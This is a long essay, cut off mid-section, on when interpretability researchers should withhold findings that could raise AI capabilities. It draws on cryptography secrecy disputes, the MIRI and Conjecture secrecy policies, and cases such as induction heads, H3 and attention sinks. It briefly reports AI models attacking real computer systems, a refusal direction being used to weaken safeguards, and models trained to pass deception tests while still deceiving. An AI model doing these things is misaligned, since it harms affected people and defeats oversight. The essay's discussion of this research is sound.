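# When to Withhold Interpretability Findings: Lessons from Secrecy Disputes in Cryptography

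## The question and the background it needs

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Many interpretability researchers want to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer. But an explanation of how a model works can also help someone build a more capable one, and researchers disagree about whether to publish findings that could be used this way.

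Suppose a team is studying why a language model loses track of its instructions. At the start of a long session, a user tells the model never to delete files without asking, and forty pages later it deletes one without asking. The team traces the failure to a group of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. On long inputs, these heads put nearly all their weight on the first word and carry nothing useful forward, so the instruction is lost. The team can build an alarm that goes off when the heads become idle, and other developers whose models share the design could do the same. The mechanism also suggests a more efficient architecture, because if a small change kept the heads from becoming idle, a model could do the same work with far fewer of them. The team has to decide whether to publish the finding.

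The case is invented but plausible. Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits long study of attention mechanisms with "numerous fundamental improvements". Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, imagine a similar case in which a researcher posts a basic insight about neural networks and learns, too late to take it back, that a company has used it to make its models more capable.

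The cheaper architecture is a capability gain, an improvement in what a model can do or how cheaply people can train or run it. When others get such a gain from work published for another purpose, such as safety, the gain is a capability externality.

### What interpretability researchers do and publish

Developers design a neural network's training process, which adjusts an enormous number of numerical settings until the network performs well. Nobody plans what each part of the resulting network does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the algorithm the network runs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes one main approach as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into simpler parts, hypothesise what each part does, and test the hypothesis. In the other main approach, they start from a concept,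 such as deception, and look for the parts of the network that correspond to it.

One of their examples is a small network trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve. Researchers worked out only afterwards that the network had instead learned to represent numbers as waves, in effect as angles, which it could add using trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

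Breaking a large network into parts is harder than that example suggests, because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers commonly train a second model to separate these mixed responses. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that in InceptionV1, a much-studied image network, much of the mixing came from flaws in the architecture. After ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, nearly all the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. If that is right, a network's design partly explains why it is hard to interpret, and an author can't always give that explanation without also giving engineering advice.

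Published findings come in several forms. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens", a tool for reading out the concepts that a language model represents partway through its processing. The tool relies on Jacobians, which are tables of how much a small change in one set of numbers changes another. An earlier version averaged them over many positions in a text and gave noisy positions as much weight as the rest. The new version groups the network's internal states into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster, and learns weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. The project also released its code, the trained lenses and an interactive demonstration, and could have withheld any of these while publishing the others.

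Safety researchers want such tools because a model's visible output may not reveal what produced it. Developers now rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, the text it generates on the way to an answer. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) warns that this check may weaken as models do more of their work internally, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team also investigates misbehaviour after the fact, including cases in which Claude models attacked real computer systems. Anthropic says some of the team's newer methods turn a model's internal activity into plain language, so that people can more easily spot unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning. As recently as January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues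 wrote that the field had produced few tools that anyone used to make leading systems safer in practice.

### Three reasons to withhold

People who argue for keeping a finding back may have quite different harms in mind.

One kind of harm is misuse by attackers. Sharkey and colleagues cite Andy Arditi and colleagues, who in 2024 found a single direction in the internal activity of chat models that governs whether the models refuse harmful requests. Other researchers then used this direction to search for inputs that weaken the refusal. They were testing the models' defences, but a criminal could follow the same steps. Such an attack removes a safeguard without making the model more capable. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) deals only with this kind of harm. It asks whether a publication gives more help to people who intend harm or to people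 who defend against it, and deliberately leaves out the wider effects of the technology's spread.

Interpretability findings can speed up capability progress in general without any attacker. A competent engineer at a law-abiding company reads about the idle attention heads and builds a cheaper model. Other engineers do the same with other papers, and more powerful systems arrive sooner, perhaps before anyone knows how to make them safe. The dispute among interpretability researchers centres on this harm. Hobbhahn and Chan frame the issue as whether findings can advance capabilities faster than they advance alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably act as people intend.

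The remaining reason is commercial advantage: a company may not want its rivals to have a cheaper architecture. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) accepts trade secrets as a legitimate ground for restricting disclosure but treats them separately from hazardous information. Navaie also warns that an exception for hazards could become "a cover for selective opacity" if no procedure governs it.

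From outside, a company that withholds a more efficient architecture for safety looks much like one that withholds it for profit, but the two should behave differently internally. A team worried about general progress has reason to hesitate before using the architecture in its own next model, while a team protecting a commercial lead will use it as soon as it can and keep it from every competitor, however careful. If the worry is misuse, the company should tell the people who maintain the defences about the finding early, even if they work for a rival. Real decisions can mix these motives, and the people making them may not be sure how much each one matters.

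### Between full publication and silence

Withholding means leaving all or part of a finding unpublished, temporarily or indefinitely. The team with the idle attention heads has at least five ways to do this.

- It could delay. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model: it released the model in stages and at first kept back the larger trained versions, for fear that people would mass-produce fake reviews and news. In the form of delay that Navaie recommends, researchers say at once that a restricted finding exists and why they are holding it, then release the material when the risk has fallen or somebody has found a remedy.
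- It could redact, publishing the explanation of the failure and leaving out the redesign.
- It could announce results without methods. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies will not publish how they did it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.
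- It could send the paper to named people or organisations, either first or only. Hobbhahn and Chan call this "differential publishing"; a plainer name is selective circulation.
- It could use the finding internally and tell nobody outside.

A team can combine these choices, for example by circulating the full paper to a few trusted laboratories, publishing a redacted version, and setting a date for releasing the rest. A team that decides to publish also chooses how widely. Hobbhahn and Chan rank the usual channels by effort and readership, from a private document to a specialist forum where many readers care about alignment, then a public preprint, and finally a major conference. The ranking is approximate, since a forum post that spreads on social media can reach more people than a conference paper.

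How well redaction works depends on which harm the team fears. Shevlane and Dafoe note that researchers can release insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools separately, and that leaving out the code and tools makes a publication harder for low-skilled attackers to apply. This offers some protection against misuse but much less against capability progress, which depends on skilled engineers with large budgets. One sentence about which attention heads to redesign may be enough for them.

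### Ciphers, keys and the NSA

A cipher is a procedure for turning a readable message into an unreadable one and back again. A key is the secret value that controls the procedure. If the procedure is "move each letter along the alphabet by a fixed number of places", the key is the number, and a key of 3 turns CAB into FDE. Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break ciphers and other cryptographic systems. An eavesdropper can break the alphabet cipher in minutes by trying all 25 useful keys. Modern ciphers have far too many keys for that, so cryptanalysts look for mathematical shortcuts.

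With a symmetric cipher, sender and receiver must share a secret key before they can communicate securely. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to avoid this, called public-key cryptography, in which each person has two linked keys. Anyone may use the public key to encrypt a message to its owner, but decrypting the message takes the private key, which the owner never shares. The scheme fails if an eavesdropper can work out the private key from the public one, so designers build it on operations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. For example, multiplying 89 by 97 is quick, but finding the two factors from 8,633 alone takes longer, and the gap becomes enormous when the numbers have hundreds of digits. A fast way to reverse such an operation would threaten every system that depends on it.

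According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), the US National Security Agency (NSA) has two missions: to break into the messages of foreign governments and to keep America's own secret messages safe. These missions can conflict, because a stronger published cipher protects both American banks and foreign ministries whose messages the NSA wants to read. In the late 1970s, the agency came into dispute with academic cryptographers because officials feared that their papers would give foreign governments ciphers the NSA could not easily break, alert those governments to weaknesses in the ciphers they already used, and endanger American codes. Wallerstein also noted that too much secrecy could damage national security, because businesses needed good encryption against fraud and sabotage.

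In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. Most of them concern convenience in the field, such as working by telegraph and needing only one operator. The second, which is still influential, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated this as "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, in which security depends only on the choice of keys, and designers treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge.

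The reasoning is that any secret may leak, so a system should contain few secrets, and they should be easy to replace. Replacing a leaked key is easier than rebuilding a system that relied on a secret algorithm. But Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule for designers, and it does not settle whether someone who finds a way to break a widely used cipher should announce it immediately. An interpretability finding also contains nothing like a key, so once the idea for a cheaper architecture leaks, nobody can fix the leak by replacing the idea.

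People compare the two fields because in both the same knowledge can protect and harm, and because ideas are harder to control than equipment. Cryptography also has about fifty years of experience with governments, companies and academics arguing over what to release. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, examines encryption, nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering as precedents for governing AI, but advises caution about copying how the US government handled encryption. Shevlane and Dafoe are wary of borrowing disclosure norms from any field, since norms that suit one may not suit another. The fields also differ in scale. In 1982 cryptography had a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and a single agency with the expertise to judge them. Wallerstein thought the government would find it far harder to identify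 dangerous papers in sciences without those features.

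## Three positions on publishing interpretability research

The main public argument about what to publish began with H3, a language model architecture whose inventors had drawn on an interpretability finding. Some AI safety researchers worried about H3 on Twitter, which led to a conversation between Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, according to a comment, evidently by Chan, under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023). In April 2023 the two published *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* and appended signed opinions from five other people, including the interpretability researchers Neel Nanda, Lucius Bushnaq and Stephen Casper, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Soares argued for closure at more length that spring in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023).

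Roughly, some writers would publish nearly everything, some would keep important findings inside a network of committed people, and Hobbhahn and Chan would decide case by case and send the risky findings to a few people first. The writers formed these opinions more than three years ago, when language models were much weaker, and some may have changed their minds.

### Publish nearly everything

Far more people work on making AI more capable than on finding out how it works. One commenter under Hobbhahn and Chan's post thought this nearly settled the question in favor of publishing, because a small field gains relatively more from a shared result than a large one does. Suppose 100 people work on interpretability and 10,000 on capabilities (made-up numbers), and a paper saves each field one person-year of work. That is 1% of a year's work for interpretability and 0.01% for capabilities.

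That calculation assumes the saving is a fixed amount, which is plausible when a paper explains one more mechanism in one more model. But everyone who trains a model can use a more efficient architecture. If it makes each researcher in both fields 1% more productive, the two fields advance in the same proportion and the smaller one gains no ground. So the difference in size between the fields is a good reason to publish ordinary papers, but a much weaker reason to publish the rare ones people are arguing about.

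People on this side also think anyone who withholds a finding should have a specific reason. One commenter argued that a physicist who suspects their work on nuclear fission could lead to a bomb should perhaps keep quiet, but that physicists who hold back work because it might vaguely help with bombs will make almost no difference. A contributor who signed only as Richard called publishing almost all interpretability work "straightforwardly good" and suspected that people who object are mostly following a moral rule rather than weighing consequences.

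1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, replied to Soares with a different argument. 1a3orn thought people underestimate the harm secrecy does because they picture interpretability as a theory that one big insight will complete. It is also a technology, and technology improves when people use it. Cars improved through a long series of small changes. PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, improved because thousands of people complained about it, corrected its documentation, added options or rewrote parts of it. If interpretability succeeds as a standard package that every PyTorch user runs, a closed group is unlikely to produce it, because the group has too few users.

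1a3orn expected interpretability tools to raise capabilities and accepted this. Looking five years ahead, 1a3orn thought a world with capabilities six months further ahead, where everyone can and does look inside their models, would be better than a world six months behind without the tools. Evidence that interpretability raises capabilities doesn't refute this argument, since 1a3orn already expected that. A critic would have to show that the gain is much larger than six months, or that people would not use the tools to make models safer.

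The argument applies to tools more than to ideas. The team with the idle attention heads could keep the redesign to itself and release its alarm for thousands of people to improve. However, a good engineer who saw the alarm might work out the redesign.

Nanda cares more about what people choose to study than about publication norms. He wants a large field that values real understanding of models, and he would be sad to see one where people gain status by making models perform better. He thinks research that would directly cause harm if published is mostly not worth doing. Before publishing, he would still ask whether a result directly helps a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding. He would not try to trace indirect effects, such as someone later building on a fundamental insight, because he finds that "too hard and paralysing to be worthwhile".

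But the other side fears the indirect effects most. Nanda knowingly accepts them, calling a better understanding of superposition "well worth the capabilities externalities". In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, which is one reason single neurons respond to unrelated things. Hobbhahn and Chan use superposition as their example of a dangerous topic, because a breakthrough might reduce the computation needed by the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, by a factor of about ten.

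Nanda also wants academics to join the field, including those who are excited about capabilities. A commenter from the University of Melbourne agreed, arguing that such people will publish something anyway and it may as well be interpretability. Another commenter, James Payor, distrusted this kind of growth. Payor argued that a field seeking approval from capabilities researchers is "drinking from a poisoned well", because they will give the most prestige to whatever helps them build stronger models.

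### Keep it inside a committed network

Soares wrote that if he had "magic coordination powers", he would create a large interpretability community whose members share everything with one another and nothing with outsiders. The members would also promise not to use the results to advance capabilities until humanity understands intelligence well enough to do so wisely.

In his own post Soares is more tentative. He guesses that interpretability is not yet close to findings that would significantly improve capabilities. He also thinks the field needs to grow and that closure would hinder this. But he expects that a field successful enough to matter for safety will accidentally produce serious capability gains before it can save anyone, so it will have to go private before then. He considers open work on capabilities a far bigger problem than open work on interpretability. He leaves it to researchers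 to decide whether to publish.

This proposal would close the field later, and some advocates of openness might not oppose it then. In the discussion under Hobbhahn and Chan's post, somebody asked whether people would publish a tool that explained every mechanism in a network in plain terms. The commenter who had made the argument about the number of researchers found the case unclear, because the main benefit of publishing is faster interpretability research, and with such a tool that research would be more or less finished.

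Bushnaq explains why success in interpretability might also bring capability gains. He thinks researchers must understand language models well enough to write one by hand before they can align a model or detect deception in it. The handwritten model would be a C program, made without any training, that performs about as well as GPT-2. People found today's architectures mostly by what Bushnaq calls "not-very-educated guesswork", so he sees little sign that they are near the limit of what the hardware and data allow. Anyone who understood models well enough to write one by hand could probably design something far better.

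A commenter who made a similar argument compared interpretability to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for reactors and for bombs. On this view, researchers can't sort safe insights from dangerous ones in advance, and often learn what an insight was good for only years later. Interpretability has done little for capabilities so far, but that isn't reassuring if the reason is, as Bushnaq says, that the field is still very bad at what it is trying to do.

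Bushnaq's argument depends heavily on its first premise, that alignment needs understanding this deep. Someone who thinks a reliable deception detector would be enough can accept the rest of the argument and still publish the detector.

The closed network also has practical problems. Bushnaq wanted people to build the infrastructure early, with stronger norms of secrecy and non-disclosure agreements based on honour rather than law. When someone asked Payor how sharing within a "local cluster" would work across several organisations, he said he mostly meant a single research group, because he had no better idea. He had no good answer for independent researchers or small organisations, though he wondered about a private forum where authors choose their readers.

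It is also unclear who could join. A company that builds and sells models can hardly promise not to use what it learns for capabilities, and another commenter pointed out that Anthropic, then the biggest publisher of interpretability research, had made no such promise. Others replied that Anthropic's interpretability team was not working to advance capabilities, but this did not persuade people who thought the company's incentives mattered more than the team's aims.

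A reader of Soares's post raised the concern that the researchers most likely to stop sharing their findings are those who already worry about alignment. The others would keep sharing, and the fastest progress might then come from teams that prefer openness and assume that more capable models will be aligned automatically.

### What happened at MIRI and Conjecture

Soares had already helped to run something like this. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), he announced that the institute would from then on keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. MIRI was looking for new foundations for AI that would let people follow its reasoning from the start, rather than taking trained networks apart. Soares called this work "deconfusion", by which he meant making muddled ideas precise enough to reason with.

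Soares used two examples from mathematics to show why such work is hard to judge in advance. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how large the error can be. It doesn't make computations faster, and anyone who discovered it could safely tell everybody. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but researchers relied on it to discover the methods that can. MIRI did not know which of the two its own results would resemble, and Soares concluded that it should release them slowly, perhaps after very long delays.

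Soares also argued that secrecy helps researchers think. He and many others at MIRI had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they had not yet considered. When MIRI held retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private, people reported thinking more freely and discussing a wider range of ideas. These are the impressions of people who were about to adopt the policy, and MIRI gave no measurements. Still, the claim contradicts the usual view that openness speeds up research, and it could be true of early, speculative work even if 1a3orn is right about tools.

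MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. It would be harder to attract and assess new researchers, get outside criticism and raise money, and keeping the secrets would take effort. The longer MIRI held a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they were to find it themselves. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that MIRI's move to secrecy was useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences.

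Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. MIRI still kept most of its other research undisclosed by default. Harm to funding, one of the feared effects of secrecy, had been modest. MIRI received about $6.4 million that year, spent a little over $7.4 million, and did not hold a formal fundraiser. In 2023 it prioritized policy and public communication over research.

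Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since ambitious research often fails in the open too. But Soares was unsure whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. Outside critics who had seen the work could have helped to answer that, perhaps sooner. The policy also produced less data than Clark had hoped for, because outsiders learned that the project had failed but not much about what it was.

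Conjecture's 2022 *Information Hazard Policy* allows staff at the AI safety company to share secret information only with specific individuals, private information with a loosely defined group, and public information with everyone. Staff should not volunteer that they are keeping a secret, but if asked directly, they should admit it and explain why.

The company restricted access even among its own staff and justified this with a calculation. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, and people leak independently of one another, the chance that thirty people all keep every secret is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. It falls to 21% if each person is 95% reliable, and to 4% at 90%.

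These rules made it much easier to make a project secret than to publish it. Anyone could ask to start a secret project, and Connor Leahy, then Conjecture's chief executive, had to justify any refusal. Leahy and every member of a secret project had to agree before it could be relaxed to private. Publishing also required every member's agreement, plus the approval of a strong majority of trusted outsiders. One reader of the policy noticed that a secret therefore became harder to release as more people learned it. Another predicted that projects would finish two months late because researchers could not reach the busy person who decided whom they could talk to. Conjecture expected secrecy to be emotionally hard on its employees, because most of them socialised mainly with colleagues, often by talking about their work.

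Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter at a company-wide meeting. A reader asked for a public follow-up after six months, but said it would be hard to write one without leaking anything. Leahy led the company until 2026 and then joined ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI. Other organisations could adopt Conjecture's rules as they stand, but the rules are not evidence that anything the company kept secret was dangerous.

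### Send risky findings to a few people first

Hobbhahn and Chan favour publishing by default, because alignment probably needs many people, newcomers can't build on work they never see, and authors take more care when they know that others will check the result. They would make an exception for findings with high potential to improve capabilities, which they would first share with a small number of trusted people and organisations.

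They describe three ways a finding can help developers. It may itself be an improvement, give somebody the idea for one, or speed up developers' existing trial and error. For example, a developer who can look inside a model and see whether it has learned a concept can adjust the training and try again much sooner.

The risk depends on the kind of finding. Hobbhahn and Chan rate the risk as very low when a paper adds one more example of a mechanism that researchers already understand. They also consider methods for detecting something inside a model fairly safe, because these seldom imply a change in design. They worry most about foundational insights, which can lead to new architectures and training methods. By this standard, the team with the idle attention heads could publish its alarm with little risk, but it should hesitate before publishing its explanation of why the heads become idle.

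Most findings change little for alignment or capabilities, but a handful, such as the paper that introduced the transformer, change the whole field. So a team's good record with minor findings is poor evidence that it will judge a major one well. Suppose that one finding in a hundred would seriously speed up capabilities. A team that published five findings without review would do no such harm about 95% of the time (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95), and it might well conclude that it had good judgement. A rule that delayed every paper would mostly delay harmless ones. Hobbhahn and Chan add that benefits are as unevenly distributed as harms, so the rare finding that does the most harm may also do the most good.

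Hobbhahn and Chan mention a reason to withhold findings that is unrelated to capability gains. If researchers publish a good test for deception, developers may train their models against it until the models pass while still deceiving people in ways the test doesn't cover. Hobbhahn and Chan would keep some safety tests in reserve for this reason.

Supporters of selective circulation argue that most of the direct benefit for alignment comes from a fairly small community of researchers, whom they can reach without publishing everything. They also oppose closing the field, because capability gains from better understanding may be safer than gains from scale and trial and error. But they concede that other developers would soon modify the well-understood designs and make them less interpretable again.

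The small circle usually leaves out people who are new to the field. Hobbhahn and Chan tell newcomers not to worry much about a first project done without a mentor, since it is very unlikely to be dangerous, and to ask someone more senior if they are worried. This is sensible advice for an individual, but Hobbhahn and Chan do not say how the senior person should decide.

Casper doubted that interpretability was the right category to worry about. He pointed out that any basic insight into machine learning can help capabilities, and that different kinds of interpretability research have very different implications. Many techniques that make a network easier to interpret also make it perform worse, and he thought it might be especially important to publish those. He wrote that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it at all, because it could be misused or imitated.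 He also argued that people who do take on risky work should have no stake in any windfall from it. Taken literally, that would rule out anyone who owns shares in the AI company they work for.

Nanda gives nearly the same advice, and researchers who follow it lose little if the risky findings and the useful ones are mostly different. But Hobbhahn and Chan think interpretability probably helps capabilities in proportion to how much it helps alignment. If so, a researcher who avoids the riskiest work also gives up much of the most valuable work. If Bushnaq's version of the argument is right, hardly any important alignment research would meet Casper's standard.

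### Later statements and practice

The worry about interpretability resurfaced in October 2024 with *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*. One commenter there worried about incentives rather than leaked insights. In the commenter's view, interpretability can attract people who might otherwise have attempted harder problems, because it yields visible, impressive results in small steps.

In January 2025 Bushnaq, Nanda and Casper co-authored a public survey of open problems with Sharkey and others, including researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By then Bushnaq was at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, Nanda at Google DeepMind and Casper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A list of unsolved problems is low-risk by Hobbhahn and Chan's standard, and Bushnaq could co-author one and still believe that the solutions should stay private.

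In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, starts from the idea that people can't stop AI progress but can choose the order in which they build things. If he is right, publishing a paper that brings forward both understanding and capability might be a good trade, since the capability was coming anyway. Soares could agree that the order matters but conclude that safety researchers should instead keep their understanding away from people who would use it to build stronger models sooner.

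In 2026, whether the laboratories published depended on the subject. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released their lens, while OpenAI and Anthropic withheld their methods for finding cryptographic weaknesses. Attackers could have used those methods directly, so the decision to withhold them is weak evidence about whether either company would withhold a finding that only made models cheaper to train.

Some defenders of interpretability have begun to count capability gains in its favour. Potts answers sceptics who think the field has produced no major innovations by listing better architectures, including H3, among its achievements. Safety researchers had cited H3 in 2023 as a reason to consider publishing less.

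### Four questions of fact

People who hold these positions want broadly similar things, and much of their disagreement is over four questions that evidence could help answer.

1. Does interpretability raise capabilities? If it hardly does, nobody needs to withhold findings on that ground. In 2023 two commenters offered each other odds on a proxy for this. They imagined asking good machine-learning engineers for the ten most useful things to read, and disagreed about whether anything on interpretability by Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, would make the list. One of the participants in that exchange guessed that publication norms could change the speed of capability progress by about 10%, which would be a large effect, but neither side had data.

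2. How soon would others find the same thing? Withholding a finding delays its use by others only until somebody else discovers it, leaks it or publishes it. If rival laboratories typically need three months, a closed network bears all the costs of secrecy for a three-month delay. If they need ten years, Soares's proposal looks much better. In 2018 MIRI mentioned independent discovery mainly as a waste of duplicated effort, but it also limits how much good secrecy can do.

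3. What does secrecy cost? 1a3orn thinks that closure would deprive interpretability of the users who make tools good. MIRI thought that its researchers would make faster progress in private, even after allowing for the loss of outside criticism and collaborators. Both could be right about different kinds of work, in which case a research group would need to know which kind it was doing.

4. Does review work? Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal needs somebody who can pick out the few dangerous findings before publication, without holding up the many harmless ones. They believe that the kind of finding is a useful guide. If the importance of an insight becomes clear only years later, as Bushnaq's side of the argument suggests, reviewers will miss some of the findings that matter most. A field in that position would have to accept those mistakes and publish, or withhold a great deal of harmless work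 in order to catch them.

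## Whether interpretability findings make models more capable

H3's inventors credited an interpretability paper, but they might have built the same design without it. For each case, we therefore need to ask how much the new design gained and how much of that gain trial and error would have produced anyway. Nobody can measure the second amount directly, but the papers sometimes include a comparison that helps estimate it.

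### Induction heads

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They predict tokens late in a document better than early ones because they have more preceding text to use. Researchers call this in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that one kind of attention head may be responsible for most of it.

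If a document mentions "Dr Okafor" and "Dr" appears again later, an induction head makes "Okafor" a more likely prediction. In general, it completes the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B], whatever A and B are. This takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "Okafor" also holds the information that "Dr" came before it. At the later "Dr", the second head attends to the position holding that information and copies the token there, "Okafor".

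Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training and disabled individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. Models gained most of their in-context learning in a short period early in training, just as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the gain in in-context learning shifted too. In small models, disabling induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, and they called their overall case preliminary and indirect.

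Causal evidence for somewhat larger models came later. For *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers disabled every induction head in three models as they predicted artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts) then did no better than chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

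This finding describes something transformers already do, so it doesn't make a model better at anything. It became useful to engineers who wanted to replace attention with a mechanism that uses less compute, because they needed to know what the replacement had to be able to do.

### H3 and Hyena

Attention is expensive on long texts because it compares every token with every other, so doubling the length quadruples the comparisons. A state space model instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it as each token arrives:

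x_i = A·x_(i−1) + B·u_i
y_i = C·x_i + D·u_i

Here u_i is the incoming token in numerical form, x_i is the state, y_i is the output, and training sets the matrices A, B, C and D. The amount of computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. But in 2022 these models were clearly worse than transformers at language.

To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, gave small models two puzzles. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and must answer "2". In the induction-head puzzle, it must recall whichever token followed a special marker. The team tested two existing state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS), and these were the scores for two-layer models:

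| Design | Induction-head puzzle (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| GSS | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The team concluded that existing designs were bad at recalling what followed a particular token and at comparing distant tokens, so they built H3 to do both. One state space component keeps the last few tokens, a second can hold a value for the rest of the text, and multiplications between them act as gates. For example, when "2" follows "a", the first component still holds "a", so a gate lets "2" into the long-term store. When "a" appears again, another gate lets "2" out.

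The team then measured perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. With about 125 million parameters, GSS scored 24.0, H3 scored 21.0 and a transformer scored 20.6, so H3 closed most of the gap between GSS and the transformer. A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest scored 19.6. The largest hybrid, with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 5.4 on another dataset, against 5.7 for a transformer of the same size. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as its transformer equivalent.

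However, a hybrid of GSS and two attention layers scored 19.8 in the same experiment, even though GSS alone had done barely better than guessing on the induction-head puzzle. Compared with GSS, the design that came out of the puzzles lowered perplexity by 3.0 points in models without attention, but by only 0.2 points when both designs had two attention layers. Presumably those two layers supplied the recall that GSS lacked. An engineer who had never heard of induction heads would have got nearly all of the improvement in the better model by combining existing layers. Much of the speed also didn't depend on the puzzles. State space layers generate text quickly whether or not they can solve them, and the team wrote a faster training algorithm that works for any state space layer.

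The associative recall puzzle was not new either. Fu and colleagues take it from a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others. The induction-head paper claimed that skills like these account for most in-context learning, which gave them a reason to take such a small puzzle seriously. That may have saved them a long search among other puzzles, or it may have saved them very little work.

Two months later an overlapping team released Hyena, which generalises H3. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) made the puzzles harder, with longer sequences and more symbols, and used them to choose among designs for the new layer. On recall over about 131,000 tokens Hyena scored 97.2%, while none of the other attention-free designs they tested scored above 2.3%. On ordinary text, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters nearly matched a transformer (perplexity 9.2 against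 9.1) with about 18% fewer operations (3.93 × 10¹⁹ against 4.77 × 10¹⁹), which the paper rounds to 20%. The smaller Hyena model saved almost no computation. At 64,000 tokens the Hyena layer ran 100 times as fast as optimised attention, but below roughly 4,000 tokens it was slower.

In the Hyena paper, designs that ranked higher on the puzzles also ranked higher on real text, a result that may matter more than Hyena itself. A two-layer model that solves puzzles takes very little compute to train, so if the ranking holds in general, a laboratory can try fifty designs on puzzles and train only the best two or three at full size. The laboratory would still be using trial and error, but each trial would take much less compute.

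It is unclear how much this line of work still matters. According to *Interpretability externalities case study*, the post that drew attention to H3 on the safety forums, the architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. Work on the underlying problem continued, and *Zoology* (2023), a paper on recall in efficient language models, cites H3, Hyena and the induction-head paper. Tri Dao, who worked on both architectures, co-wrote more state space papers in 2023 and 2024. But neither the H3 nor the Hyena paper tested a model above 2.7 billion parameters, and the leading companies publish little about their architectures, so outsiders can't tell how much of this work the strongest models use.

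### Attention sinks

The team with the idle attention heads is invented, but real models have similar heads. An attention head divides its attention among the tokens so far, and the shares must add up to 100%. When no token is relevant, the attention still has to go somewhere, and in many trained models it goes to the first token. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues described this formally in 2023 and called it an attention sink.

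They also used it to keep a model running on an endless stream of text. Such a model must drop old tokens to save memory, but dropping the very first ones removes the sink, and the model's output deteriorates sharply. If the model keeps the first few tokens as well as the recent ones, it continues to work without retraining. Here the finding led almost directly to the fix. Somebody could have found the same fix by trying different sets of tokens to keep, but without knowing about the sink, they would have had little reason to keep the opening words of a long conversation. The gain is limited because the model still can't recall the text it has dropped.

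Another remedy is to let the head do nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, a paper led by Alibaba's Qwen team, added a gate after each head:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

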